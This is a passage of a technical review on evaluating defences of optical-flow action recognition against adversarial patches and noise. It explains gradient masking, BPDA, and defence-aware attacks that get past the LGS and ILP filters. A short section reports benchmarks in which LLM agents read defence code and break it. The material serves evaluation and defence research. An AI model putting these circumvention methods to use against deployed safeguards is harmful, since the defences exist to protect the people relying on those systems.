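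Because of the rescaling, LGS can blacken harmless texture. Suppose the three pixels are faint gravel instead of a patch, with brightness 0.54, 0.46 and 0.54. Their contrast is a tenth of the patch's, but the rescaled gradients are identical, so LGS blackens the same four pixels. In a real frame, LGS rescales over the whole picture, so a stronger edge elsewhere would usually keep faint gravel from being blackened. But the strongest edge always gets the value 1, whether or not anyone has attacked the frame, so a cluster of strong edges, such as a fence, can be marked in an ordinary video.

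### How Anand and colleagues tested the filters

Anand and colleagues judged LGS and ILP by action classification. According to Scheurer and colleagues, Anand's group trained its patches without knowledge of either filter and saw an improvement with FlowNetC as the flow estimator. Scheurer and colleagues also point out that the evaluation didn't establish how the filters affected the quality or robustness of the flow.

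A *vanilla attack* is optimised against the undefended model, while a *defence-aware* or *adaptive attack* is optimised against the defended model, with knowledge of the defence. Nothing in the optimisation of a vanilla patch discourages sharp contrast, which is what LGS and ILP search for. An attacker who knew about the filters could look for a smoother patch that still corrupts the flow, so success against vanilla patches is little evidence that the filters would stop that attacker.

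Using FlowNetC also made a large improvement easier to find, because it was the most fragile network in Ranjan and colleagues' tests. Treating the result as evidence about flow estimation in general assumes that it carries over to networks that attacks damage much less. When Scheurer and colleagues later measured the flow directly on seven networks, the filters helped only FlowNetC.

The accuracy gain is also a *confounded result*, a measured effect that could come from the defence or from another part of the system, with no way to tell which. The filter may have left a large flow error in place, as in the earlier example with the tolerant classifier.

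### Correcting the video until its motion is consistent

Zhang and colleagues designed their defence against a different threat, faint noise spread over the whole video, and tested it more thoroughly. Their recogniser, I3D, has no appearance stream and labels the video using only RAFT's flow, which removes one confounder.

As described earlier, the defence adjusts the frames until the estimated flow fits the video. If the flow at position (x, y) in frame t is (u, v), the pixel at (x+u, y+v) in the next frame should have the same brightness. The photometric loss adds up the mismatches over n pixels and all neighbouring frames:

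$$L_{\text{photo}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \sum_{x,y} \left| I_{t+1}(x+u,\,y+v) - I_t(x,y) \right|$$

For example, suppose a ball of brightness 0.9 moves five pixels to the right across a wall of brightness 0.3. The correct flow, (5, 0), points to the ball in the next frame, so the mismatch is 0. If an attack changes the estimate to (−5, 0), the vector points to the wall, and the mismatch is 0.6.

A second term penalises flow that bends abruptly, except where the image itself has an edge, since real motion often changes at the outline of an object. With V for the flow and I_c for colour channel c, its horizontal part is

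$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_c \Big|\frac{\partial I_c}{\partial x}\Big|\Big)\,\Big|\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2}\Big|$$

and the vertical part has the same form. The exponential is close to 1 on a plain surface and close to 0 at a strong edge, so a bend in the flow costs little there.

The weighted sum of the two terms is the motion consistency loss, L_MC. The defence lowers L_MC by changing the video's pixels in 20 small gradient steps, keeping each pixel within 12 units of its received value. This limit is larger than the attacker's, which was 8 in the main adaptive tests. After the last step, RAFT recomputes the flow and I3D labels it.

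Zhang and colleagues also built a stricter version that requires the flow to be consistent when the video runs backwards and between frames half a clip apart.

### Results against ordinary attacks

The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the result back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. The evaluation also used AutoAttack, which combines different attack objectives. As a control, random noise of the same size replaced the defence. The table gives the percentage of UCF-101 clips labelled correctly.

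| Attack | No defence | Random noise | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | – | 84.0 |
| PGD, budget 4 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 78.5 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 73.9 |
| PGD, budget 16 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 54.5 |
| AutoAttack, budget 8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 75.3 |
| One altered frame | 34.3 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| Flickering colours | 34.0 | – | 79.5 |

Their claim of gains of up to 72 points comes from the AutoAttack row. On HMDB-51, a second dataset of action clips, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.3% to 57.9% and barely lowered accuracy on clean clips.

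Random noise barely helped against PGD, so the correction has to follow the motion loss to work against PGD. Against the single-frame attack, however, noise alone accounted for more than half of the improvement from 34.3% to 76.6%, so the gain can't all be credited to corrected motion.

The flickering attack adds a constant colour shift to each frame. Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't significantly distort the flow, but it raised the loss because the brightness no longer matched between frames. In lowering the loss, the defence suppressed the colour shift, and accuracy rose by 45 points. I3D receives only flow, so the flow must have changed a little, but too little to stand out in the pictures. Small errors in the right places can evidently still fool a classifier that tolerates large untargeted ones.

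RAFT refines its optical flow estimate in 12 repeated steps, and gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through these steps. When Zhang and colleagues calculated gradients through all 12, the undefended system labelled over 20% of clips correctly under PGD with a budget of 8. Accuracy fell to 10.5% when they calculated gradients through only two steps, while still using all 12 for the final prediction. About half of the apparent robustness had come from poor gradients, so they used the two-step version throughout.

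### Results when the attacker accounts for the defence

Zhang and colleagues then designed three defence-aware attacks. The *consistency-aware attack* raises the classification error while keeping L_MC low, so that the defence has less to correct:

$$\max_\delta \; L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda L_{\text{MC}}$$

L_CE is the classification error, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying consistent. The *flow-preserving attack* instead penalises any change in the estimated flow:

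$$\max_\delta \; L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \left| G(x+\delta) - G(x) \right|_p$$

For both attacks, they searched for the λ that most damaged the defended system. The third attack used BPDA, which runs the correction normally but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. They tested all three attacks on 200 clips with a budget of 8.

| Attack | No defence | Defence | Defence with more constraints |
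|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Consistency-aware | 28.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Flow-preserving | 64.5 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| BPDA | 18.5 | 20.5 | 25.5 |

The defence that had scored 73.9% under PGD fell to 20.5% under BPDA, only 2 points (four of 200 clips) better than no defence. The stricter version scored 7 points (14 clips) better than no defence, but lost 4.5 points on clean video. Zhang and colleagues present the 7 points as evidence that the defence remains robust, which seems generous for so small a sample.

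But the comparison is also unfair to the defence, because the attacker designed the BPDA videos for the defended system, which makes them less effective against the undefended one. An attacker facing the undefended system would use AutoAttack, which left it at 2.4%. If each system faces the strongest attack reported for it, the gap is about 23 points. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different numbers of clips and a better adaptive attack might lower the defended score further.

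### Whether the defence repaired the flow

Zhang and colleagues' central hypothesis is that restoring a clip's motion also restores its correct label. They support it with pictures of the flow on clean, attacked and defended clips, in which the defended flow looks much like the clean flow. They also plot the motion consistency loss over many videos. The loss is low on clean videos, much higher on attacked ones, and low again after the defence. They do not report an EPE for any of these videos.

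The loss is a poor substitute for the EPE. On the plain wall in the earlier example, a vector that is wrong by ten pixels still points to a pixel of brightness 0.3, so the mismatch is 0. The defence also minimises this same loss, so a lower value afterwards shows that the optimiser reduced the loss, but the flow could still be wrong wherever the image has little texture.

The researchers had no true flow for UCF-101, so they could not compute the quality score. They could still have computed the robustness value, which needs only the estimator's predictions before and after the attack, because they had already computed both to draw the pictures. The flow-preserving attack's objective even includes the distance between two flow fields, but they reported its results only as accuracy.

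The classifier receives only flow, so penalising changes in the flow was bound to weaken that attack. The undefended system's 64.5% accuracy under the attack is therefore little evidence for the hypothesis. To learn how much the classifier depends on accurate motion, a reader would need to know how much the attack changed the flow.

The missing measurement matters most for BPDA, because the 20.5% result is compatible with two possibilities. If the correction restored the flow and I3D still gave the wrong label, that would count against the motion hypothesis, and the classifier would need its own protection. If the flow stayed corrupted, the correction failed, and a better one might help.

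### When accuracy is the right measure

Classification accuracy is a sound measure when the defence protects the classifier itself. *PatchZero* (2022) presents a filter that detects patch pixels and blanks them before the input reaches an image classifier, an object detector or a video classifier. It trains the filter in two stages to withstand adaptive attacks, and the downstream model needs no retraining. The video classifier's label is the protected component's own output, so no later stage can hide or exaggerate the filter's effect.

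Researchers still report accuracy for newer video defences. *FMVP* (2026) cleans attacked videos with a generative model and reports over 87% accuracy against PGD, in experiments on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The "flow" in its full title refers to flow matching, a way of training generative models, not motion between frames, so its accuracy figures shouldn't be taken as evidence about optical flow.

Kim, Cintas and colleagues instead worked on the flow estimator itself. Their framework, SADL, uses features from a flow network's inner layers to detect and locate patch attacks, without special training. Detecting an attack is a separate task from restoring the flow, so it needs its own score.

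Only one of the studies of flow-based recognition reported a flow error, and it was not among those that tested a defence.

| Study | Measured on the flow estimator | Measured on the whole recogniser | Attacks that accounted for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Nothing | Accuracy of the motion stream | No defence tested |
| Ranjan and colleagues | EPE with and without a patch | Nothing | No defence tested |
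| Anand and colleagues | No quality or robustness value | Action classification under patch attack | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pictures of flow and values of the motion loss | Accuracy on clean and attacked clips | Three |

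## How is an attack built that takes the defence into account?

Anand and colleagues tested LGS and ILP only with vanilla patches, which show little about how well the filters would work against an attacker who knows about them. Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned this, mostly by breaking one another's defences.

### The record in image classification

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew the detector and its weights, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

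On handwritten digits, one of the detectors caught 98.5% of attacks designed without taking it into account. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm at the network with the detector built in, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than in attacks on the unprotected network.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. New attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for a seventh. The claims held for the other two, which relied on adversarial training. Adversarial training has held up since, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that it scales poorly to large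 models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

Later defences did no better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. In the same year, Chiang and colleagues attacked LGS and another patch filter, digital watermarking. According to Scheurer and colleagues, neither filter protected an image classifier once the attack replaced the steps that block gradients. LGS had therefore already done poorly in classification when Scheurer and colleagues tested it on optical flow.

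### Gradient masking and how BPDA gets round it

Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on gradient masking, which they traced to three causes. Some defences contain a step without a usable derivative, as LGS and ILP do. Others act at random, like Hwang and colleagues' frame shuffling, so a single gradient describes only one random draw. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws instead, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Gradients can also vanish or explode in a long chain of calculations, as Zhang and colleagues found with RAFT's 12 refinement steps.

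A one-line defence is enough to show the first problem. Suppose a filter turns every pixel either black or white:

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness x = 0.4 and the error in the estimated flow is 3q(x) pixels, where the filter q outputs 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. The attacker can raise the error from 0 to 3 pixels by pushing x above 0.5. But q is flat around 0.4, so its derivative there is 0, and the chain rule gives a gradient of 3 × 0 = 0. The optimiser therefore never moves the pixel, and the filter appears to block the attack completely.

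Athalye and colleagues addressed this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter forwards but replaces it with a similar function that has a usable slope when calculating the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, s(x) = x, which has a slope of 1, so the gradient becomes 3 × 1 = 3. If each step is 0.02 times the gradient, the pixel moves from 0.4 to 0.46 and then to 0.52. The real filter now returns 1 and the error jumps to 3 pixels. This error is genuine because the forward calculation used the real filter, and the stand-in was used only to choose the direction of each step.

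The stand-in has to resemble the step it replaces. If the filter turned dark pixels white and bright pixels black, the identity function would push pixels the wrong way, and the attacker would need s(x) = 1 − x. If the filter barely changes the image, the identity function is usually close enough, though the attack may need more steps than it would with exact gradients.

One of the ICLR defences, thermometer encoding, worked much like this example. It replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds the value passed, so with ten levels 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. Its developers' attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but BPDA left it with 0% under the same perturbation budget. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, which BPDA cut to 30%. Adversarial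 training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the classifier less robust.

Masking can often be detected from attack results. An attacker who can use the network's gradients should do at least as much damage as one who can't, so a reversal of that order is a sign of masking. The thermometer network with adversarial training, for example, kept 80% accuracy against its developers' gradient attack but only 67% against images made for a different network. Two other signs are that one large gradient step does more damage than many small ones, and that an attack allowed to change the image by any amount sometimes fails. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every case.

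### Whether newer defences survive

Many recent defences clean the image with a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it in steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) observed that most developers of these defences treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack because it avoids calculating gradients through all the denoising steps.

BPDA is a poor test of diffusion-based defences, at least when the identity function stands in for the diffusion model in the gradient calculation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared what different filters do to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, so the identity function is a reasonable stand-in for those filters. Diffusion models noticeably alter even clean images, so the identity function gives poor gradients, and a failed BPDA attack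 is weak evidence that the defence works. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculated exact gradients through the whole chain and averaged them over the defence's randomness. Under this attack, two well-known diffusion defences, DiffPure and GDMP, performed worse than their developers had claimed.

Kassis and colleagues (2025) developed DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, gradual changes to an image, which diffusion models find difficult to remove. When *TARO* (2026) applied it on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of two standard diffusion defences fell to 0.0%. The new defence proposed in the same paper kept 90.1% accuracy, but its developers ran that test themselves, and the field's history is a reason to wait for an independent test.

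Simple filters also do badly against attacks that account for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attack accounted for it. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but both drops are too large to be due to chance.

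The recent evidence closest to LGS and ILP comes from object detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences and found that adaptive attacks could get round many of them. LGS was among the easier ones to get round, since the attacker only had to add a loss term that rewards smooth patches.

A defence called PAD largely withstood attack. Zheng and colleagues say this is because PAD contains a complex segmentation model, which makes an attack difficult to optimise. That should worry anyone considering PAD, because gradient masking also makes attacks difficult to optimise. Their explanation for two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, is more reassuring. Zmask looks for unusually strong network activations, and Jedi looks for high image entropy. According to Zheng and colleagues, a patch that suppresses either property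 also loses much of its power to fool the detector. If so, better gradients wouldn't help the attacker much.

Some developers still count blocked gradients as a benefit. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that blocking the attacker's gradients significantly improves accuracy under white-box attack, although it also reports tests with BPDA. *VideoPure* (2025), which presents a diffusion defence for video recognition, reports tests with four adaptive attacks, but three of them use BPDA, which may be unsuitable for attacking a diffusion model.

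A thorough test can require a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion defence that took two days on two A100 processors, even though the defence had been weakened to only nine denoising steps. The attack started with 64 correctly classified images and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, or nine images. But Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

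### Automating the attacks

Every new defence needs its own attack, so researchers have tried to build attacks automatically. In 2021, Yao and colleagues built a tool for assembling adaptive attacks, according to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could read a defence's code and break it without help.

One benchmark for AI agents contains 51 working implementations of defences for image classifiers, plus 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level. The best agent on the exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of the 24. The best agent on the real research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51.

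The other 40 defences aren't necessarily robust. The agent had to complete four tasks in order, and it lost most of the defences before it reached a serious attack:

| Task | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier in a form the attack can use | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many gradient steps | 11 |

For 20 defences, the agent failed at the first task, which is a software problem. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, often because the agents called functions that this version doesn't have. When an agent could run the code but not make it differentiable, the defence usually contained a step with no simple substitute, so finding a good one for BPDA still took skill that these models lacked.

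The two models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current agents would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) used agents to invent new attack algorithms against language models, but for vision defences it still cited the 2025 scores. *Auto-ART* (2026) has so far only proposed a follow-up benchmark built from actively maintained code. Neither benchmark is designed for optical flow, where people still have to build the attack by hand.

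### Adapting the attack to optical flow

Scheurer and colleagues extended Chiang and colleagues' attack on LGS to optical flow and built a corresponding attack on ILP. Both filters find areas with sharp changes in brightness, then blacken them (LGS) or paint over them (ILP). Four steps in these filters block the gradient, so each needed its own substitute.

| Step | Filter | Slope used in the backward calculation |
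|---|---|---|
| Selecting suspicious blocks | LGS and ILP | 1 |
| Checking each marked pixel against a threshold | ILP | 1 |
| Clipping the darkening factor | LGS | 1 for values between 0 and 1, otherwise 0 |
| Inpainting | ILP | 1 for pixels left alone, 0 for pixels painted over |

Scheurer and colleagues found that clipping caused most of the lost gradients in LGS. A marked pixel with a rescaled gradient of 0.04 keeps 40% of its brightness, so the attacker can still see the effect of changing it. A pixel whose rescaled gradient is well above the limit of about 0.067 becomes completely black and stays black if the attacker changes it slightly.

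For these pixels the stand-in has a slope of 0 as well, so BPDA doesn't tell the attacker how to improve them. Scheurer and colleagues solved this by also discouraging the sharp contrasts that the filters look for. With P for the patch, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\cos} + \alpha\,\lVert \nabla P \rVert \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ILP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\cos} + \alpha\,\lVert \Delta P \rVert$$

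where the attacker tries to make the loss as small as possible. The first term, L_cos, is the cosine loss that Ranjan and colleagues used, which is lowest when the patch has reversed the direction of the flow. Scheurer and colleagues left the patch's own area out of it, so the attack gets credit only for damage elsewhere in the image. The second term penalises first derivatives for LGS and second derivatives for ILP, to match what each filter measures.

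A smooth patch can escape LGS. Suppose the sharpest edge in the frame, at a lane marking, is a brightness step of 0.4. A patch whose brightness changes by only 0.05 from one pixel to the next has a rescaled gradient of 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. If the filter uses block averages, as in the earlier example, a block full of such pixels also averages 0.125, which is below the threshold of 0.15. LGS therefore passes the patch to the flow estimator unchanged.

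The penalty applies only inside the patch. The patch may appear anywhere in the scene, so it can't blend into every background, and its border may still trigger the filter.

The penalty matters even though its weight α is only 10⁻⁸ and the cosine runs from −1 to 1. For a pixel that the filter has blackened or painted over, the cosine term has a gradient of zero, so the penalty alone determines which way the pixel moves. How far it moves depends on the optimiser.

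### Training the patches and choosing the settings

Scheurer and colleagues first chose the filters' settings, looking for values that worked well against the vanilla patch on FlowNetC without changing the flow much on clean frames. The order matters because Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete. If a developer changes the defence after seeing the attack, that attack is no longer adaptive.

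They then trained round patches, 100 pixels across, on driving scenes. At each step they placed the patch at a random position, rotated it by up to 10 degrees and scaled it by up to 5%. Training took 2,500 steps, or 1,000 for FlowFormer, a large, slow network. They used two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, while the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) uses only the gradient's sign and moves each by a fixed amount.

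Scheurer and colleagues tried ten settings on most networks, combining several step sizes with two ways of keeping the pixels within the valid brightness range. For each setting, they trained four patches from different random starts and averaged the results. They then kept the setting that did the most damage. A real attacker could also keep the best of the four patches, so the averages somewhat understate the threat.

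The choice of setting made a large difference for FlowNetC. The table gives robustness values, in pixels, for two networks protected by ILP and attacked with patches designed to get past it. It covers the five settings that use the same method of limiting brightness.

| Optimiser | Step size | FlowNetC with ILP | RAFT with ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10 | 11.55 | 1.40 |
| SGD | 100 | 3.17 | 1.43 |
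| I-FGSM | 0.01 | 57.46 | 1.12 |
| I-FGSM | 0.1 | 54.74 | 1.36 |
| I-FGSM | 1 | 3.84 | 1.37 |

Every row uses the same loss and defence. A team that tried only SGD with a step size of 100 would report that ILP protects FlowNetC well, although another setting does 18 times as much damage. The best setting for FlowNetC is also the worst of the five for RAFT, so a team can't tune the attack on one network and reuse the settings on another.

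The tiny penalty weight may explain part of this pattern. I-FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, so a pixel that only the penalty affects still moves by a full step. Under SGD, the same pixel would barely move in 2,500 steps. Scheurer and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for I-FGSM's failure at the largest step size, where the attack probably overshoots.

Comparing the ILP-aware attack with the vanilla patch would have revealed the weak settings. The vanilla patch moved the flow of the ILP-protected FlowNetC by 4.66 pixels. Five of the ten settings for the ILP-aware attack did less damage than that, even though an attacker who knows about the filter could always use the vanilla patch instead. If an adaptive attack does less damage than a vanilla one, the evaluator should suspect that the attack is weak before concluding that the defence works.

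Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience in 2017, when one detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to the loss, which used the network's probabilities. These vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance the terms of the loss. They built a different loss and defeated the detector.

### Attacking the flow or attacking the label

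For a defended pipeline H(G(D(x))), the attacker can try to corrupt the flow or the final label. Write δ for the change to the frames, d for a distance between flow fields and y for the correct action. The two objectives are

$$\max_\delta\; d\big(G(D(x+\delta)),\, G(D(x))\big) \qquad\qquad \max_\delta\; L_{\text{CE}}\big(H(G(D(x+\delta))),\, y\big)$$

Scheurer and colleagues pursued the first goal, with the cosine loss in place of a distance. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacks pursued the second.

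These objectives can favour different attacks. In a clip of a goalkeeper making a save, for example, one patch might corrupt the flow of the crowd by 20 pixels over a quarter of the picture, giving an endpoint error of 5 pixels. Another might shift the flow around the goalkeeper's arms by 2 pixels over 2% of the picture, giving an endpoint error of only 0.04 pixels. If the classifier mostly uses the person's outline, only the second patch changes the label, so optimising against the label would favour it even though optimising against the flow would favour the first.

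An evaluation therefore needs both attacks. Attacking only the flow may miss small errors that fool the classifier, like those that Zhang and colleagues' flickering attack probably caused, and attacking only the label may miss large errors that this classifier happens to tolerate.

A failed attack on the label doesn't show that the flow estimator is robust, even if the classifier is sensitive to flow, because the classifier can mask the gradient. Suppose the classifier gives the correct action a probability of 0.999. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that action's raw score is then 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so an optimiser like SGD starts with tiny steps. If the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the gradient is 0 and the optimiser doesn't move, even if the flow estimator is as fragile as it was before the defence.

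A team could start the attack on the label from a patch that already corrupts the flow, where the classifier may be less certain and the gradients more useful. Carlini and Wagner did something similar against one detector, starting with an image that already fooled the classifier and adjusting it until the detector missed it too.

Attacking the flow directly is also simpler because it needs no classifier or action labels. Scheurer and colleagues could therefore run the same test on seven flow estimators, using driving scenes that have no action to recognise.

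## What happened when the optical flow component was tested alone?

Scheurer and colleagues left out the action classifier and tested LGS and ILP on the flow estimator. They used seven networks: FlowNetC, its redesigned version FlowNetCRobust, SpyNet, PWC-Net, RAFT, and two other highly accurate networks, GMA and FlowFormer.

Each network was run without a filter, with LGS and with ILP. Each version was tested against a vanilla patch, one designed to get past LGS and one designed to get past ILP. The patches were trained on KITTI Raw, a collection of driving video, and tested on 200 frame pairs from KITTI 2015, which come with ground-truth optical flow.

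### Errors on ordinary video

The quality scores, in pixels, come from frames that nobody attacked.

| Network | No defence | LGS | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 11.10 | 13.13 | 12.77 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 24.74 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 14.52 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 |

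Both filters made the flow less accurate on all seven networks, and RAFT's error more than doubled. ILP reduced accuracy slightly less than LGS on every network. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to ILP's second check on each pixel and to its inpainting, which leaves fewer black holes in the image.

They also point out that the defences harm accurate networks more. This is clearly true in percentage terms, since LGS raised GMA's error by about 150% and SpyNet's by about 5%. In pixels, however, LGS added 0.94 to GMA's error and 1.12 to SpyNet's. The filters add a broadly similar amount of error to each network, but it matters more for a network that had almost no error to begin with.

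### Errors under attack

The next table gives robustness values, again excluding the patch's own area. The "matching patch" is the one designed to get past the filter in use.

| Network | No defence, vanilla patch | LGS, vanilla patch | LGS, matching patch | ILP, vanilla patch | ILP, matching patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
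| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

On six of the seven networks, the filters made the robustness value worse even against the vanilla patch, the attack they were supposed to stop. The vanilla patch changed RAFT's flow by 0.33 pixels without a filter and by 1.45 with LGS. A patch designed around LGS raised this only to 1.46, so measuring RAFT's flow would have revealed the problem without a defence-aware attack.

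FlowNetC is the opposite case. Both filters look excellent against the vanilla patch, and their weakness shows only against the matching patches. Against its matching patch, ILP removes only a quarter of the movement that the vanilla patch caused without a filter.

### Why FlowNetC is the exception

As in Ranjan and colleagues' tests, patches did far more damage to FlowNetC than to the other networks, which left more error for a filter to correct. Without a defence, the vanilla patch raised FlowNetC's error against the true flow from 15.42 to 84.48 pixels. RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer recognised the patch as a stationary object and gave it zero flow, so the flow around it stayed accurate. Even a perfect filter could have improved RAFT's robustness value by only a third of a pixel.

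The direct test used driving scenes instead of action clips, but it suggests that the flow had improved when Anand and colleagues saw their gain in action recognition with FlowNetC. The gain doesn't carry over to flow estimators in general, or from an uninformed attacker to an informed one.

The gain was also of little practical use. With LGS and a vanilla patch, FlowNetC's flow still moved by 3.75 pixels, more than the flow of any of the other six networks moved without a defence.

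### The checkerboard test

The matching patches for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer were full of fine, high-contrast noise, even though the attack's loss rewards smoothness. The filters can easily find this kind of noise.

Scheurer and colleagues found that with LGS on and no patch in the scene, RAFT's flow field was badly wrong around a car. Adding the LGS-aware patch improved the flow there. They inferred from this that the filter was destroying useful detail all over the clean frame, and that the noisy patch concentrated the filter's changes in one place.

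The filters' rescaling step probably explains this. Suppose the sharpest edge in a frame has a gradient of 0.4, and a block of road texture has an average gradient of 0.08. Rescaling turns the block's average into 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.15, so the filter marks the texture as suspicious. If a black-and-white checkerboard with a gradient of 1 is added to the scene, the block's rescaled average falls to 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the filter leaves the road unchanged and removes the checkerboard.

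To test their explanation, Scheurer and colleagues drew a checkerboard patch by hand, without optimising it against any network. It moved RAFT's flow by only 0.19 pixels without a defence, but by 1.45 pixels with LGS and 1.53 with ILP. The pattern barely disturbs RAFT alone, so the extra movement must come from how the filters respond to it. Against ILP, the checkerboard did better than the matching patch on four networks, including RAFT.

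The supplement by Scheurer and colleagues also compares these flows with the true flow. RAFT with ILP had an error of 1.36 pixels on clean frames and 0.70 with the checkerboard present, close to the 0.63 of undefended RAFT on clean frames. The checkerboard, used here as an attack, therefore removed most of the error that the defence had added.

The checkerboard also explains FlowNetC's remaining error with LGS. It changed the output of the LGS-defended FlowNetC by 3.69 pixels, almost as much as the vanilla patch (3.75). LGS had apparently neutralised the vanilla patch almost completely, and the remaining error came from the filter changing different parts of the frame.

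### What the robustness value leaves out

These results show a weakness in the robustness value, which measures the attacked flow against the defended network's own unattacked flow. If the filter makes the unattacked flow inaccurate, the value can be high even when the attacked flow is accurate.

The triangle inequality makes this precise. Write Q for the defended network's error against the true flow on clean frames, Q′ for its error under attack, and R for its robustness value. If all three averages cover the same pixels, then

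$$\lvert Q - Q' \rvert \;\le\; R \;\le\; Q + Q'$$

If the attacked flow matched the true flow everywhere, Q′ would be 0 and the robustness value R would equal the clean error Q. For RAFT with LGS, R would then be 1.42. The measured value was 1.46.

That near-equality fits Scheurer and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. The attacked flow still had an error of 0.94 pixels, and with that figure the inequality allows anything from 0.48 to 2.36. The averages also cover different pixels. The quality score uses only the pixels for which KITTI 2015 gives the true flow, while the robustness value uses every pixel outside the patch.

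An evaluator could compare the attacked flow with three references. Suppose an object moves 4 pixels to the right. The undefended network estimates 4.5 pixels on clean frames, and the defended one estimates 2 on clean frames and 4 under attack.

| Reference | Value of the reference | Distance from the attacked estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True flow | 4 | 0 |
| Undefended network's clean output | 4.5 | 0.5 |
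| Defended network's clean output | 2 | 2 |

The true flow is the natural reference for anyone who needs accurate motion, and Ranjan and colleagues used it, but it requires labelled frames and a decision about what the true flow is on the patch. The undefended network's output needs no labels, and Scheurer and colleagues used it when choosing the filters' settings. However, using it as the reference counts the original network's mistakes as correct, which is a serious problem for FlowNetC, whose error on clean frames is over 15 pixels. Using the defended network's own output shows how much an attacker can change what the next stage receives. This also needs no labels, but it mixes the attack's effect with the damage the filter does on clean frames.

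The choice matters because it changes the ranking. The next table gives errors against the true flow on clean frames and under attack. The attack uses the vanilla patch for undefended networks and the matching patch for defended ones.

| Network | No defence: clean → attacked | LGS: clean → attacked | ILP: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 → 84.48 | 16.70 → 34.41 | 16.46 → 65.02 |
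| FlowNetCRobust | 11.10 → 12.64 | 13.13 → 11.68 | 12.77 → 12.31 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 → 25.11 | 25.15 → 25.28 | 24.74 → 25.29 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 → 15.27 | 14.61 → 15.43 | 14.52 → 15.65 |
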